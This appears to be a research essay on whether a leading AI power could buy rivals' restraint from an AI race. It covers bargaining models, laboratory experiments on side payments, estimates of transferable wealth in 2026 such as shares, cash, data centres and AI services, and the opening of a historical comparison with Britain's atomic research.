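One large payment at the start seems to solve this problem. The partner would already have the money, so it would not have to guess whether the leader will still be paying in ten periods. In the numerical example, at a gap of 2, if the partner stayed out for good without receiving any technology, the leader would gain about 47 and the partner would lose about 33. A payment of 40 would therefore leave each of them about 7 better off than a race.

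But once the partner has the 40, it can still race. It ends up with 2.6 if it keeps its word and 35.3 if it races. Racing is better by the same 33 as before, because the partner has the money either way. The leader can foresee this, so it does not pay. An offer to pay afterward instead would run into the commitment problem.

Stafford and Trager conclude that lump sums do not work unless some authority can enforce the contract. In their model, the partner can decide in every period whether to do research. Outside the model, a lump sum might also work if the partner sold something it could not quickly replace, such as its stock of advanced chips, and handed it over as the money arrived. The partner would then be less able to race until it could buy or build more, and the leader would not have to rely on its promises.

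### Where only money works

Money has advantages that are easy to miss in the unravelling argument. Stafford and Trager found cases in which both kinds of deal hold, some in which only a technology deal holds and some in which only a money deal does. They also note that a money deal is safer if an unforeseen event tempts the partner back into the race, because the partner starts from further behind than it would under a deal that shared technology.

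In their own numerical example, money does better than technology, at least if the leader pays at the end of each period. Regular payments could hold at gaps of 1, 2 and 3, while technology works only at 2. The payments do not unravel, because a step is valuable enough for the partner to keep researching however far behind it is. Research would bring it 3.42 per period on average, for 1.25 in costs and accident damage. The partner can therefore always make the leader worse off, so the leader always has a reason to keep paying.

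Money is also easier to adjust. The technology deal has a fixed rate of one old step for each new one, which is too little for a partner one step behind. The leader cannot give more steps, because that would close the gap. At a gap of 3, the leader falls short instead, by only 0.5. A licence fee of about 0.1 per step, paid by the partner, would cover this, although Stafford and Trager do not consider payments from partner to leader.

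Unravelling is therefore a danger mainly when the partner will lose its leverage, as a leader close to dominance hopes it will.

### When one side can cheat in secret

So far both states have been able to see everything. Stafford and Trager also tested two versions in which one side can hide something.

In the hidden-research version, the partner can accept the leader's technology and secretly do its own research. The leader would detect this if an accident happened or if the partner made full use of knowledge the leader had not shared, so the partner must leave such discoveries unused until it openly joins the race. For some parameter values, cheating is still worthwhile for the partner, so the leader refuses the deal from the start. For others, the deal holds even though the leader cannot check. This happens, for instance, when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely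 or very harmful, because the drawbacks of secret research then outweigh the chance of winning. In some cases the partner would not cheat even if its secret research could never cause an accident, because it gets the leader's older discoveries for free anyway.

In the hidden-discoveries version, the partner cannot tell when the leader has made a discovery, so the deal requires the leader to hand over one step on a fixed schedule, such as every third period. If the chance of a discovery is 0.4 per period, the leader would go three periods without one about a fifth of the time, and the gap would then shrink by one step. If the gap closes completely, the leader has nothing left to hand over, and the partner cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses. The deal can still be worth making if both the chance and the value of a discovery are in a middle range and each discovery is unlikely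 to be the last.

These results are encouraging, but each version lets only one side cheat, and two real rivals could cheat at the same time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models secrecy on both sides, with two firms whose race exposes them to a common disaster. Neither firm pays the other. Each can keep to a safe pace for fear that the other will start racing again, but it sees the other's progress only when the other releases a model. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race however short the delay in seeing each other's progress. At intermediate risk, they hold back only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk they can hold back whatever the delay. A long gap between what a leader has built and what it has released therefore weakens the kind of threat on which the technology deal depends.

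### Testing the assumptions

**The model assumes that both sides know the gap.** In the numerical example, a one-step error about the gap turns a deal into a race. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024) describes how a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in speed, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the race. A leader that wants to give up less in a deal may therefore gain by revealing its strength, but this could also show a partner that the gap is smaller than the partner thought.

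**There are only two players.** Stafford and Trager leave models with more players to later work. With a third state in the race, the leader could buy one partner's restraint and still face competition, and it would have to decide whom to punish when something went wrong. The number of competitors can matter a lot in a different model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), in which AI companies compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Gan sets the model so that the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when three companies race. It falls to 53 percent with two companies and rises to 81 percent with four or five. These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, which suggests that a leader would need to pay every serious rival.

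In Gan's model, companies slow down most when each publishes all its findings at once, because nobody can then get ahead. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent. Stafford and Trager's deal relies on the leader staying ahead, so sharing everything would destroy it. The results differ because publication in Gan's model removes every company's chance of a private lead, whereas a state that is already ahead and expects to win has to agree to give up its lead.

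**The technology goes no further than the partner.** In the model, sharing technology creates no new accident risk for the partner, and no third party can steal or misuse what is shared. Stafford and Trager consider only the welfare of the two competitors, and say that other people might be better off with a total ban on the most dangerous research. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access can spread dangerous capabilities, and that sharing may narrow the gap and tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The constant-gap deal addresses the concern about the gap, but only as long as the leader controls what the partner learns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and keeps absorbing the leader's methods even without a deal. If knowledge leaks in this way, the partner already has much of what the leader is offering as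 payment, and the leader cannot punish the partner by cutting off the supply.

Keeping the partner able to race is also risky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A trailing state that is moderately hostile or less capable does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. When the rivalry is very hostile, a capable state that is close behind is more likely to cut corners on safety. If a technology deal with such a state broke down, the race could be more dangerous than if the leader had shared nothing.

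**The winner never shares the prize.** In the model, the loser pays its cost forever. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows what sharing the prize could do in a race between two states that must each decide when to deploy an AI that might cause a global disaster. The disaster would hit both, so it does not affect the choice between going first and going second, and both deploy too early. Tan calculates the share of the prize that the loser would need for this to stop:

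(1 − π) × D ÷ (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)

Here π is the chance that the AI is safe, D is each state's loss in a disaster and I is the cost of the investment. If π is 0.8, D is 100 and I is 10, the loser needs 40 percent. Tan has in mind a treaty like the Windfall Clause, so this too would be a promise to pay later.

Such a promise could also hinder early payments. If both states believed that whoever won would treat the other gently, the harm from losing would fall. In Stafford and Trager's example, a fall from 4 to 1 is enough to end the technology deal, because the leader fears losing less and stops sharing.

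**Stafford and Trager's model does not show that a leader could find AI technology that is useful but harmless.** They describe a bargain in which the leader shares one kind of technology and the partner gives up another. But in their mathematics, all the steps lie on one ladder with transformative AI at the top. A shared step is safe only because it is old, and every step the leader hands over takes the partner closer to the top, which preserves the partner's threat.

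Finding it may be hard. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the parts of technology are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful ones. He thought that attempts to keep military science apart from open science worked for "perhaps half a decade". Even safety technology may be hard to share, although the leader gains when others have fewer accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that states can share complex nuclear safety technology only with close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Similarly, the safety methods a rival most needs might be the ones that reveal most about an AI leader's own systems.

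## Laboratory experiments on side payments and shifting power

Models of bargaining assume that each party works out which option leaves it better off and chooses it. Economists and political scientists have tested this assumption by having students play simplified versions of such bargains. The students know the odds, deal with anonymous strangers through a computer, and earn real money in amounts that depend on their choices.

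### Paying a rival to stay out

A side payment is money that one party gives another to settle a dispute or stay out of a contest. Drug companies, for example, sometimes pay makers of generic copies to delay entering the market. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested such payments on 104 American undergraduates. Two players compete for a prize of 60 francs, an experimental currency worth 30 to the dollar. Each buys lottery tickets at one franc each, a computer draws the winning ticket, and neither player gets back what they spent. Players who cared only about money would spend 15 francs each, which together is half the value of the prize, and each could expect to gain 15.

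The students played 30 rounds, usually against a different opponent each time. A baseline group of 32 went straight to the lottery. In a second group of 36, one player (the payer) could first offer the other (the recipient) a binding payment, and a recipient who accepted it gave up the contest. In a third group of 36, the payment was not binding, so the recipient could take the money and compete anyway. Kimbrough and Sheremeta calculated that the payer should offer 15 francs if the payment is binding, and the recipient should accept, but that the payer should offer nothing if it is not binding.

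Students in the baseline spent an average of 29.3 francs each, almost twice the predicted amount, which left each pair with only 1.4 of the 60 francs on average. Avoiding the contest was therefore worth about twice as much as the theory implied.

| Offer, out of 60 francs | Binding: recipient accepts and stays out | Non-binding: recipient accepts | Non-binding: recipient stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
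| 0 to 20 | 17 percent | 66 percent | 9 percent |
| 20 to 40 | 69 percent | 96 percent | 33 percent |
| 40 to 60 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 46 percent |

Binding payments prevented about two thirds of the contests, but they had to be larger than predicted. Payers offered 26.2 francs on average, and recipients still refused almost a third of the offers. The refused offers averaged 23.3 francs, but students in this group who went on to compete earned only about 3.5 from the contest, so refusing cost a recipient about 20 francs.

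Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some students enjoyed winning for its own sake and that others turned down offers they thought unfair. People also refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. In a 1994 version of that game by the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, players who had earned the right to propose offered less and had fewer offers refused. In the side-payment experiment, the computer assigned the roles at random. A leader whose partners think it has earned its lead might be able to pay less, but it is safer to assume that a partner will want close to half of what is at stake, even when it could expect much less from a contest.

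Non-binding payments were much less effective at buying restraint. Payers made offers in 370 of 540 rounds and recipients accepted 327 of them, but only 78 of the 540 contests were avoided. Even if all 78 followed an accepted payment, three quarters of the recipients who took money then competed against the payer.

The payers lost money on their larger offers. A payer won 60 francs if the recipient stayed out and about 6 on average from a contest, so restraint was worth about 54. An accepted offer of 20 breaks even only if it raises the chance of restraint by 37 percentage points, and an offer of 40 only if it raises it by 74. Overall, recipients of offers between 20 and 40 stayed out 33 percent of the time, and even those who received the largest offers did so only 46 percent of the time.

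The non-binding payments still helped. Students in that group spent about 24 francs each when they competed, compared with 29.3 in the baseline. Pairs kept 18.7 francs of the prize on average, while those in the binding group kept 42.8. Over 60 percent of the non-binding group's gain came from lower spending in contests rather than from avoiding them. Smaller offers may have signalled goodwill, since payers who offered more also spent less on tickets afterwards. A leader that fails to buy a partner's restraint might therefore still get a less intense race. In the experiment, though, recipients took most of the gain, earning 14.0 francs per round while payers earned 4.7, compared with 0.7 for each player in the baseline.

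Some students did keep their side of the bargain. Students who offered more as payers also tended to stay out more often as recipients (a correlation of 0.44). A payer who could recognise such people would do better than these payers did, but the students could not tell whom they were facing.

### When one side is about to grow stronger

In that experiment both players were equally strong throughout. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, instead tested Fearon's case of a declining state facing a rising one. Two players divide one point, worth a dollar, in every round. The rising player proposes a division, and the declining player accepts it or forces a lottery that costs each of them 0.2 points. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery is 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent in later rounds. The winner takes the whole point in that round and all later ones.

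The rising player can give away all of the first round's point, so the game allows an early payment, but only from what exists at the time. Half of the 72 students played with a 30 percent chance that each round would lead to another, and half with a 70 percent chance, so the second group had more expected future rounds at stake.

Tingley's formulas give the smallest offer the declining player should accept in each case. With a 30 percent chance of another round, it is 0.73 points. With a 70 percent chance, refusing is worth about 2.13 points on average, and accepting leaves only 0.56 to come from later rounds. The declining player would therefore need 1.57 points now, but the rising player has only 1 to offer.

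| | 30 percent chance of another round | 70 percent chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Early payment needed | 0.73 | 1.57 (impossible) |
| Refusals of offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 24 percent | 43 percent |
| Refusals of offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 35 percent | 61 percent |

Students refused generous offers more often when the future was longer, as Fearon's argument implies, and the difference was clearest once they had more practice. Across offers of every size, Tingley found a smaller and statistically weaker gap, with refusal rates of 63 percent in the long game and 51 percent in the short one. Students in the short game rejected offers more often than the theory predicts, partly because the offers were too low. Payers offered 0.63 on average even the second time through, and recipients in both groups almost always refused offers below half.

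Even in the long game, where no possible offer was large enough, recipients accepted 39 percent of the offers of 0.7 or more. Accepting meant giving up at least 0.57 points on average if the rising player later drove the hardest bargain available. These recipients may have disliked the gamble, hoped the rising player would be generous later, or not done the calculation. A leader could read this as encouraging evidence that some partners will accept an early payment that a careful calculation would reject.

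But this advantage may shrink with experience. Tingley ran the long game again with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture offered more. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to refuse, but the margin of error ran from −5 to 25 points, so this difference may be due to chance. Governments with professional analysts are probably more like the trained students than the beginners.

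Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated the effects of the commitment problem from those of private information, such as hidden strength. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was about to shift, private information did not significantly change that rate. If that holds outside the laboratory, a leader gains little by proving how strong it is unless it can also make its later promises believable.

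A declining party might also get a larger payment by committing in advance to refuse low offers. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025), recipients had this option in a game without shifting power and used it less aggressively than theory predicts.

### Fighting to end the cost of peace

Tingley's declining player fights because the rising player cannot pay enough today. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) studied an obstacle that larger payments would not remove. Their players are equally strong, but each has to spend on arms in every round of peace because neither can trust the other to disarm.

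In their experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, divided a prize of 100 points per round. Each paid 30 points for arms. If both chose to settle, they split the prize equally, leaving each with 20 points. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points of the prize and the computer picked a winner at even odds. From the next round on, the winner took all 100 points and paid nothing for arms, while the loser got nothing. Each pair chose only once, and the split was fixed, so nobody could offer a side payment.

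| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27 percent | 51 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 | 55 | 63 percent | 13 percent |
| 75 percent | 80 | 155 | 66 percent | 8 percent |

Fighting pays better than settling once the chance of another round exceeds a third, because it ends spending on arms. Of the 72 students, 47 followed this incentive, fighting more often in at least one of the longer games than in the one-round game and less often in none of them. Still, about a quarter of the choices in the one-round game were to fight, although fighting left both players worse off, and about a third of the choices in the longest game were to settle. Only 8 percent of pairs in the longest game avoided a fight, because either player could start one.

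When the chance of another round is 75 percent, the two players together can expect 310 points from fighting and 160 from settling, so no payment between them could make both prefer peace. By the formula in McBride and Skaperdas, settling matches fighting in that game only if each player's arms spending when they settle falls from 30 points to 5. A leader and a rival that both keep spending heavily in case the other cheats could be in a similar position, and verification might then help them more than a larger payment.

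### Savings, strangers and gifts of technology

An early payment in AI would combine risks that these games test separately. In the non-binding game, the recipient can cheat but the payer never grows stronger. In Tingley's game, the payer grows stronger, but a recipient who accepts an offer cannot fight until the next round. Tingley's payer can also offer no more than the current round's point, and McBride and Skaperdas attribute the conflict in Fearon's model to that limit. An experiment that gave the payer savings of two points would test whether recipients actually accept an offer of 1.57 points. A version that let recipients fight after accepting would show how many keep the deal.

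The stakes were small. Kimbrough and Sheremeta's students took home $22 on average, of which $20 was a fee for taking part. McBride and Skaperdas gave their students enough points at the start that nobody would go bankrupt. A student who refused a good offer out of pride lost less than a dollar, and only if the experimenters drew that round for payment. Governments might be less willing to refuse a good offer out of pride when billions are at stake. They might also refuse any sum if they believed that losing would threaten their survival, and no laboratory can expose players to that threat.

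**The players were strangers acting alone.** Because opponents changed each round, a student who took the money and competed anyway lost no future payments and suffered little for a bad reputation. A leader who pays in instalments can stop paying, which should make recipients keep their word more often than these students did. People also make side payments outside the laboratory. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a study in which 42 percent of rural households in Paraguay admitted giving gifts to potential thieves in the hope of deterring them. But governments, unlike the students, have factions and successors. Tingley suggests testing military officers and expects that experienced leaders would behave more as the theory predicts, but sees no reason why they would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from the students.

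**In the side-payment experiment, payments were always money and did not increase the recipient's ability to compete.** Every player could spend up to 60 francs on lottery tickets, regardless of any payment received. Larger offers did not lead recipients to spend significantly more. Those who accepted a payment and then competed spent 22.9 francs on average, compared with 28.6 for those who refused one. This is mildly reassuring about transfers of money, at least when the recipient already has enough to compete. Giving chips or model weights would be more like giving tickets, because it would directly help the recipient compete.

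## How much value exists to hand over now

In the laboratory games, the payer already held whatever it offered. A leader in AI has to find the money, and most of the wealth that makes dominance attractive does not exist yet. At the end of 2026, the United States and its AI companies had some income, some assets such as cash and chips, and far more paper value, meaning the price investors put on the companies' future profits. Paper value is also the hardest of the three to turn into something a partner can keep.

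### Income

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). In the third quarter, it took in $17 billion and OpenAI took in $10 billion (EconoTimes 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*). At that pace, the two would together take in $108 billion a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of world output. Even as a single company whose revenue was all profit, they would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause.

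Neither company has a profit to share. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, mostly because of how it accounts for convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Audited documents seen by Zitron (2026) put the loss at about $38.5 billion, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The smaller figure equals revenue minus the $34 billion of spending, so the larger one probably includes charges outside ordinary operations. Growth has also slowed. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

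A share of revenue would at least pay something now, but not much. One percent of Anthropic's revenue was about $46 million in 2025, based on the total in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and would be $680 million a year at the third-quarter pace.

The federal government has far more to draw on. It spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, of which it borrowed about $1.8 trillion. American foreign aid was about $60 to $70 billion a year in the early 2020s, before the Trump administration cut it sharply in 2025. A $50 billion payment to one partner would have used most of a year's aid at the earlier level, but less than 1 percent of federal spending. The obstacle is that Congress would have to vote for the money.

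### Cash and data centres

Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its stock market listing in November 2026 and a private sale of shares. Leases and other deals commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). About $50 billion would remain after the first year's commitments, and paying that much to partners would leave the company short of money for the following year.

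The largest spending is on data centres. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. That is about 2 percent of American output, so the resources exist, but private companies control them and plan to use them for other purposes.

A leader could build some of these data centres on a partner's soil as payment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used a detailed financial model to estimate that a year's delay in opening costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. That is more than 5 percent of the site's value, which implies a value somewhere near $10 billion. A partner that accepts data centres instead of money should therefore care a great deal about electricity connections and permits, because a site that opens three years late loses a good part of its value. OpenAI has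 more hardware of its own to hand over than Anthropic, because it more often buys its chips and servers while Anthropic mostly rents cloud capacity.

### What a Marshall Plan would cost today

Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, mostly as grants, or roughly 1.1 percent of American output a year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of output in its peak year, equal to about $122 billion today, and the Apollo programme at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. At 1.1 percent of today's output, a new Marshall Plan would cost about $335 billion a year.

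That would be five times the old aid budget and would raise federal borrowing by nearly a fifth. It is also far less than in the bargaining models, where the leader can hand over everything it produces in the first period. The Marshall Plan, which Americans still remember as exceptionally generous, handed over about a hundredth of US output. A transfer on that scale could satisfy a supplier or a small state, but not a rival with a real chance of winning.

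### What it would cost a partner to refuse

A partner can also try to do without the leader. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a programme by the European Union, Canada, Australia and perhaps other democracies to build AI models as good as the best American ones would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
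| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American AI companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents at the start | $3 billion |

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, admits to not being an expert on chips and data centres and claims only that the estimate is the right order of magnitude. Leicht also assumes that the United States would keep selling the coalition about 3 million advanced chips.

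The $500 billion is the cost of refusing, and the higher that cost is, the smaller the early payment needs to be. Suppose the coalition thinks it has a 40 percent chance of a success worth $1.5 trillion to it. The programme is then worth $600 billion and costs $500 billion, so a payment of a little over $100 billion would beat it. If success were worth $3 trillion, the payment would have to exceed $700 billion. The estimated value of success therefore matters much more than the estimated cost. If the leader offered the full $500 billion, it would pay $125 billion a year, well under half the rate of the Marshall Plan.

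Delay favours the leader. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. In the example above, a six-month delay would reduce the programme's value to zero, and the leader would then have no reason to pay. Partners that intend to use this alternative as leverage would do better to bargain soon.

The leader may not need to offer benefits to the whole coalition. Leicht worries that the United States could persuade one member, such as Britain, to leave by offering it large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. To prevent this, *The Moonshot* proposes that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the outset, in a form they cannot take back if they leave. These commitments would also be early transfers, made by the partners to one another.

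The coalition might also be bluffing. Leicht doubts that any treasury would fund such a speculative venture and thinks it will probably never happen. Individual countries are spending far less. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* judges that scattered national projects "measured in the low billions" are unlikely to change the strategic balance. A leader that shares these doubts will offer very little for a promise not to build.

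### Shares as payment

Shares in an AI company give a leader something to hand over before the wealth exists, because investors will pay for future profits today.

A hypothetical company has a 10 percent chance of succeeding spectacularly and being worth $30 trillion in ten years. Otherwise, it will be worth $1 trillion. Its expected value in ten years is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1 = $3.9 trillion. Investors who discount the future at 10 percent a year would pay about $1.5 trillion for it now, and more than three quarters of that price comes from the unlikely success. A partner that received 5 percent of the shares would have about $75 billion on paper and could sell them immediately.

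Like borrowing, selling the shares creates no new wealth, but it changes who has to trust the leader. If American pension funds buy the shares, they take on the risk that the government will one day seize the profits, but their members can vote, a protection that a foreign partner lacks. The leader would rather the partner kept its shares, because a partner that has sold them no longer loses anything if the leader's companies fail.

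In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere be allowed to buy their shares, up to perhaps 20 percent for any one country. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the more powerful kinds. Bostrom argues that rivals with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He says such a stake is "certainly not enough" for now to make America's rivals give up their own programmes, though it might make those programmes smaller or less urgent. Even a rival that trusted the United States to respect its shares might still race, because it would fear depending on American technology for its security.

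In Bostrom's plan, governments pay for their shares. They get the opportunity to invest, but the only transfer is any discount the leader gives on the market price. Anthropic's private sale in November came close to this arrangement, with suppliers as the buyers. Seven companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and an investment arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the public offering price of $83. By December 1 the shares traded above $110, giving the seven a paper gain of over $8 billion.

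The American government owns few of the shares it would want to give away, and buying them on the market would cost the budget as much as giving cash. A company could instead issue new shares, diluting its existing owners. If a partner received 5 percent of the enlarged company, the existing owners would keep 95 percent. They would lose nothing if the deal raised the company's value by at least 5.3 percent. The continued supply of a scarce machine might well be worth that much. Restraint by a distant rival is harder to value, and it would benefit every American AI company, including those that gave nothing.

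The philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving away shares in a joint AGI project to countries that agree to stop training frontier models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan, in which the United States would lead the project and hold 52 percent. Eight founding partners, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would hold another 15 percent, and other countries and companies could buy 23 percent. The project would reserve the last 10 percent for all countries that make this commitment, dividing half of it equally among them and half by population. MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

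If the project were worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, the reserved shares would be worth $150 billion. With about 190 countries taking part, each would receive roughly $400 million plus about $9 per inhabitant.

| Country | Approximate value of its shares | Per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|
| Island state with 100,000 people | $400 million | $4,000 |
| Country with 50 million people | $850 million | $17 |
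| India or China | $13–14 billion | $9–10 |

The formula is generous to very small countries, which have little leverage. China would get about $13 billion to stop training frontier models, a fraction of what China would need to give up a real chance of winning the AI race. MacAskill's plan adds other benefits, such as cheap access to the project's AI and a commitment not to use AI against a country's sovereignty, but these are access and promises rather than wealth handed over now. The shares would work better as a reward for countries that were unlikely to race anyway.

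### Why the paper value is uncertain

Investors have priced in only part of the value of dominance. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together, OpenAI and Anthropic were worth about $2.75 trillion on paper, a little over 2 percent of one year's world output. Investors who expected either company to soon control much of the world economy and pass the profits on to shareholders would surely have paid more.

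A partner that thinks dominance is more likely than the market price implies may therefore value shares above that price. In the invented example, a partner that puts the chance of spectacular success at 30 percent, rather than the market's 10 percent, would value its 5 percent stake at $187 billion, compared with a market price of $75 billion. But it also has more reason to doubt that a dominant leader would honour the shares. If it expected to be paid in only a quarter of those successes, the stake would be worth about $57 billion to it, and it would do better to sell at the market price.

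The American government can review and block foreign stakes on national security grounds, and it could tax an AI company's profits heavily, nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Foreign holdings are most at risk when relations break down, as in 2022, when Western governments froze about $300 billion of reserves belonging to Russia's central bank.

Bostrom suggests several protections, including treaties, data centres abroad that the United States could not easily seize, and remote switches. With the switches, each of a group of countries would hold a cryptographic key, and American data centres would stop unless enough of those countries kept sending approval. These protections would preserve leverage only as long as the United States could not bypass them or replace the machines. Bostrom also hopes that wealthy and influential shareholders would oppose any seizure because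 they would lose money too. Their opposition would help against full nationalisation, but much less against a measure aimed only at foreign owners, which could leave American shareholders richer.

Share prices can also swing widely in the months a deal takes to negotiate. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Investors had earlier expected Anthropic to list at $2 trillion, but it listed at $1.5 trillion. Its shares then rose from about $82 to above $110 in a week, adding roughly $500 billion to the company's paper value, about as much as Leicht's entire programme would cost. No company could have turned that gain into cash as quickly. Anthropic sold about 8 percent of itself to raise $119.5 billion, and OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion, less than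 1 percent of its latest valuation (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). A leader that tried to sell a third of either company would push the share price down.

These swings could suit a partner if shares rose whenever dominance came closer, because the payment would then grow as the partner's leverage shrank. But shares fell in the autumn while AI kept improving quickly, because investors worried about financing, a possible crackdown by the new Congress and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive. A partner could therefore lose leverage and money at the same time. It could ask for a fixed dollar amount of shares, with the leader adding more if the price fell, but it would then rely on the leader to keep paying.

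### Payment in AI services

AI services are the easiest thing for a leading company to give, and their market value falls very quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

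Suppose a leader promises a partner a fixed amount of AI use every year for four years, and one year's use costs $10 billion today. At today's prices, the promise is worth $40 billion. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the second year's use would cost about $770 million, the third year's $59 million and the fourth year's less than $5 million. The four years together would be worth about $10.8 billion, nearly all of it in the first year.

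The services would be as useful as before. A health ministry that needs ten million documents translated would gain as much from the translations in 2029 as in 2026. But by 2029 a country that refused the deal could buy the same translations for almost nothing, so providing them would no longer compensate the partner for holding back. The leader's costs would also fall, so the promise would be cheap to keep and a poor measure of how much the leader is giving up.

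A partner could ask for a fixed dollar amount of services, which would buy more each year, or for a share of the leader's computing capacity. That capacity is scarce, and Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one large cluster of chips from Elon Musk's company xAI. A partner could also ask for use of the newest model at any given time, since Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of performance and the best models may stay expensive. Each of these options gives the partner only access, which can be lost, as it was for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

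Handing over the newest model itself would avoid that risk, but it could cost a company far more than the lost sales to one partner. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Reed, Leicht says that if middle powers released a competing open model, American companies worth $1 trillion that rely on selling exclusive models would have only about four months to sell each one. If a model given as payment were leaked or resold, it could do similar damage to the share prices from which the leader hopes to pay its other partners.

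### What a leader could pay within a year

The amounts below are rough upper limits for late 2026. They cannot be added together, because a company that gives away cash or services is worth less to its shareholders.

| Instrument | Feasible within a year | Who holds it | What survives if the leader changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from the foreign aid budget | Less than the $60–70 billion of the early 2020s | The partner | All of it, if kept outside the leader's banks |
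| Special grant on the Marshall Plan's scale | About $335 billion, if Congress agreed | The partner | All that has arrived |
| Company cash | Perhaps $50 billion from Anthropic | The partner | All that has arrived |
| New shares that the partner keeps | $138 billion for 5 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI | The partner, under American law | The title, for as long as American courts honour it |
| New shares that the partner sells | Less than $138 billion, since a large sale lowers the price | The buyers | The money from the sale |
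| Data centres on the partner's soil | About $10 billion per 100 megawatts, limited by construction time | The partner, if it owns the site | The buildings, and the chips if they work without the leader |
| AI services | About $11 billion for a tenth of the two companies' sales | The leader | Only the benefits of past use |
| Share of current profits | Nothing, since there are none | Nobody | Nothing |

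## Three historical bargains: payment received and promises broken

Governments have made bargains like this before and later changed their minds, which gives some record of what a partner keeps. In the 1940s Britain shared its early atomic bomb research with the United States and later received promises of a lasting partnership. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads on its soil in exchange for reactor fuel, debt relief and assurances about its borders. That year North Korea also froze its plutonium programme in return for yearly oil shipments and a pledge of two new reactors.

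### Britain and the American atomic bomb

Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235, rather than the tons scientists had assumed. By July 1941 a government committee code-named MAUD had concluded that a bomb was feasible, though very costly.

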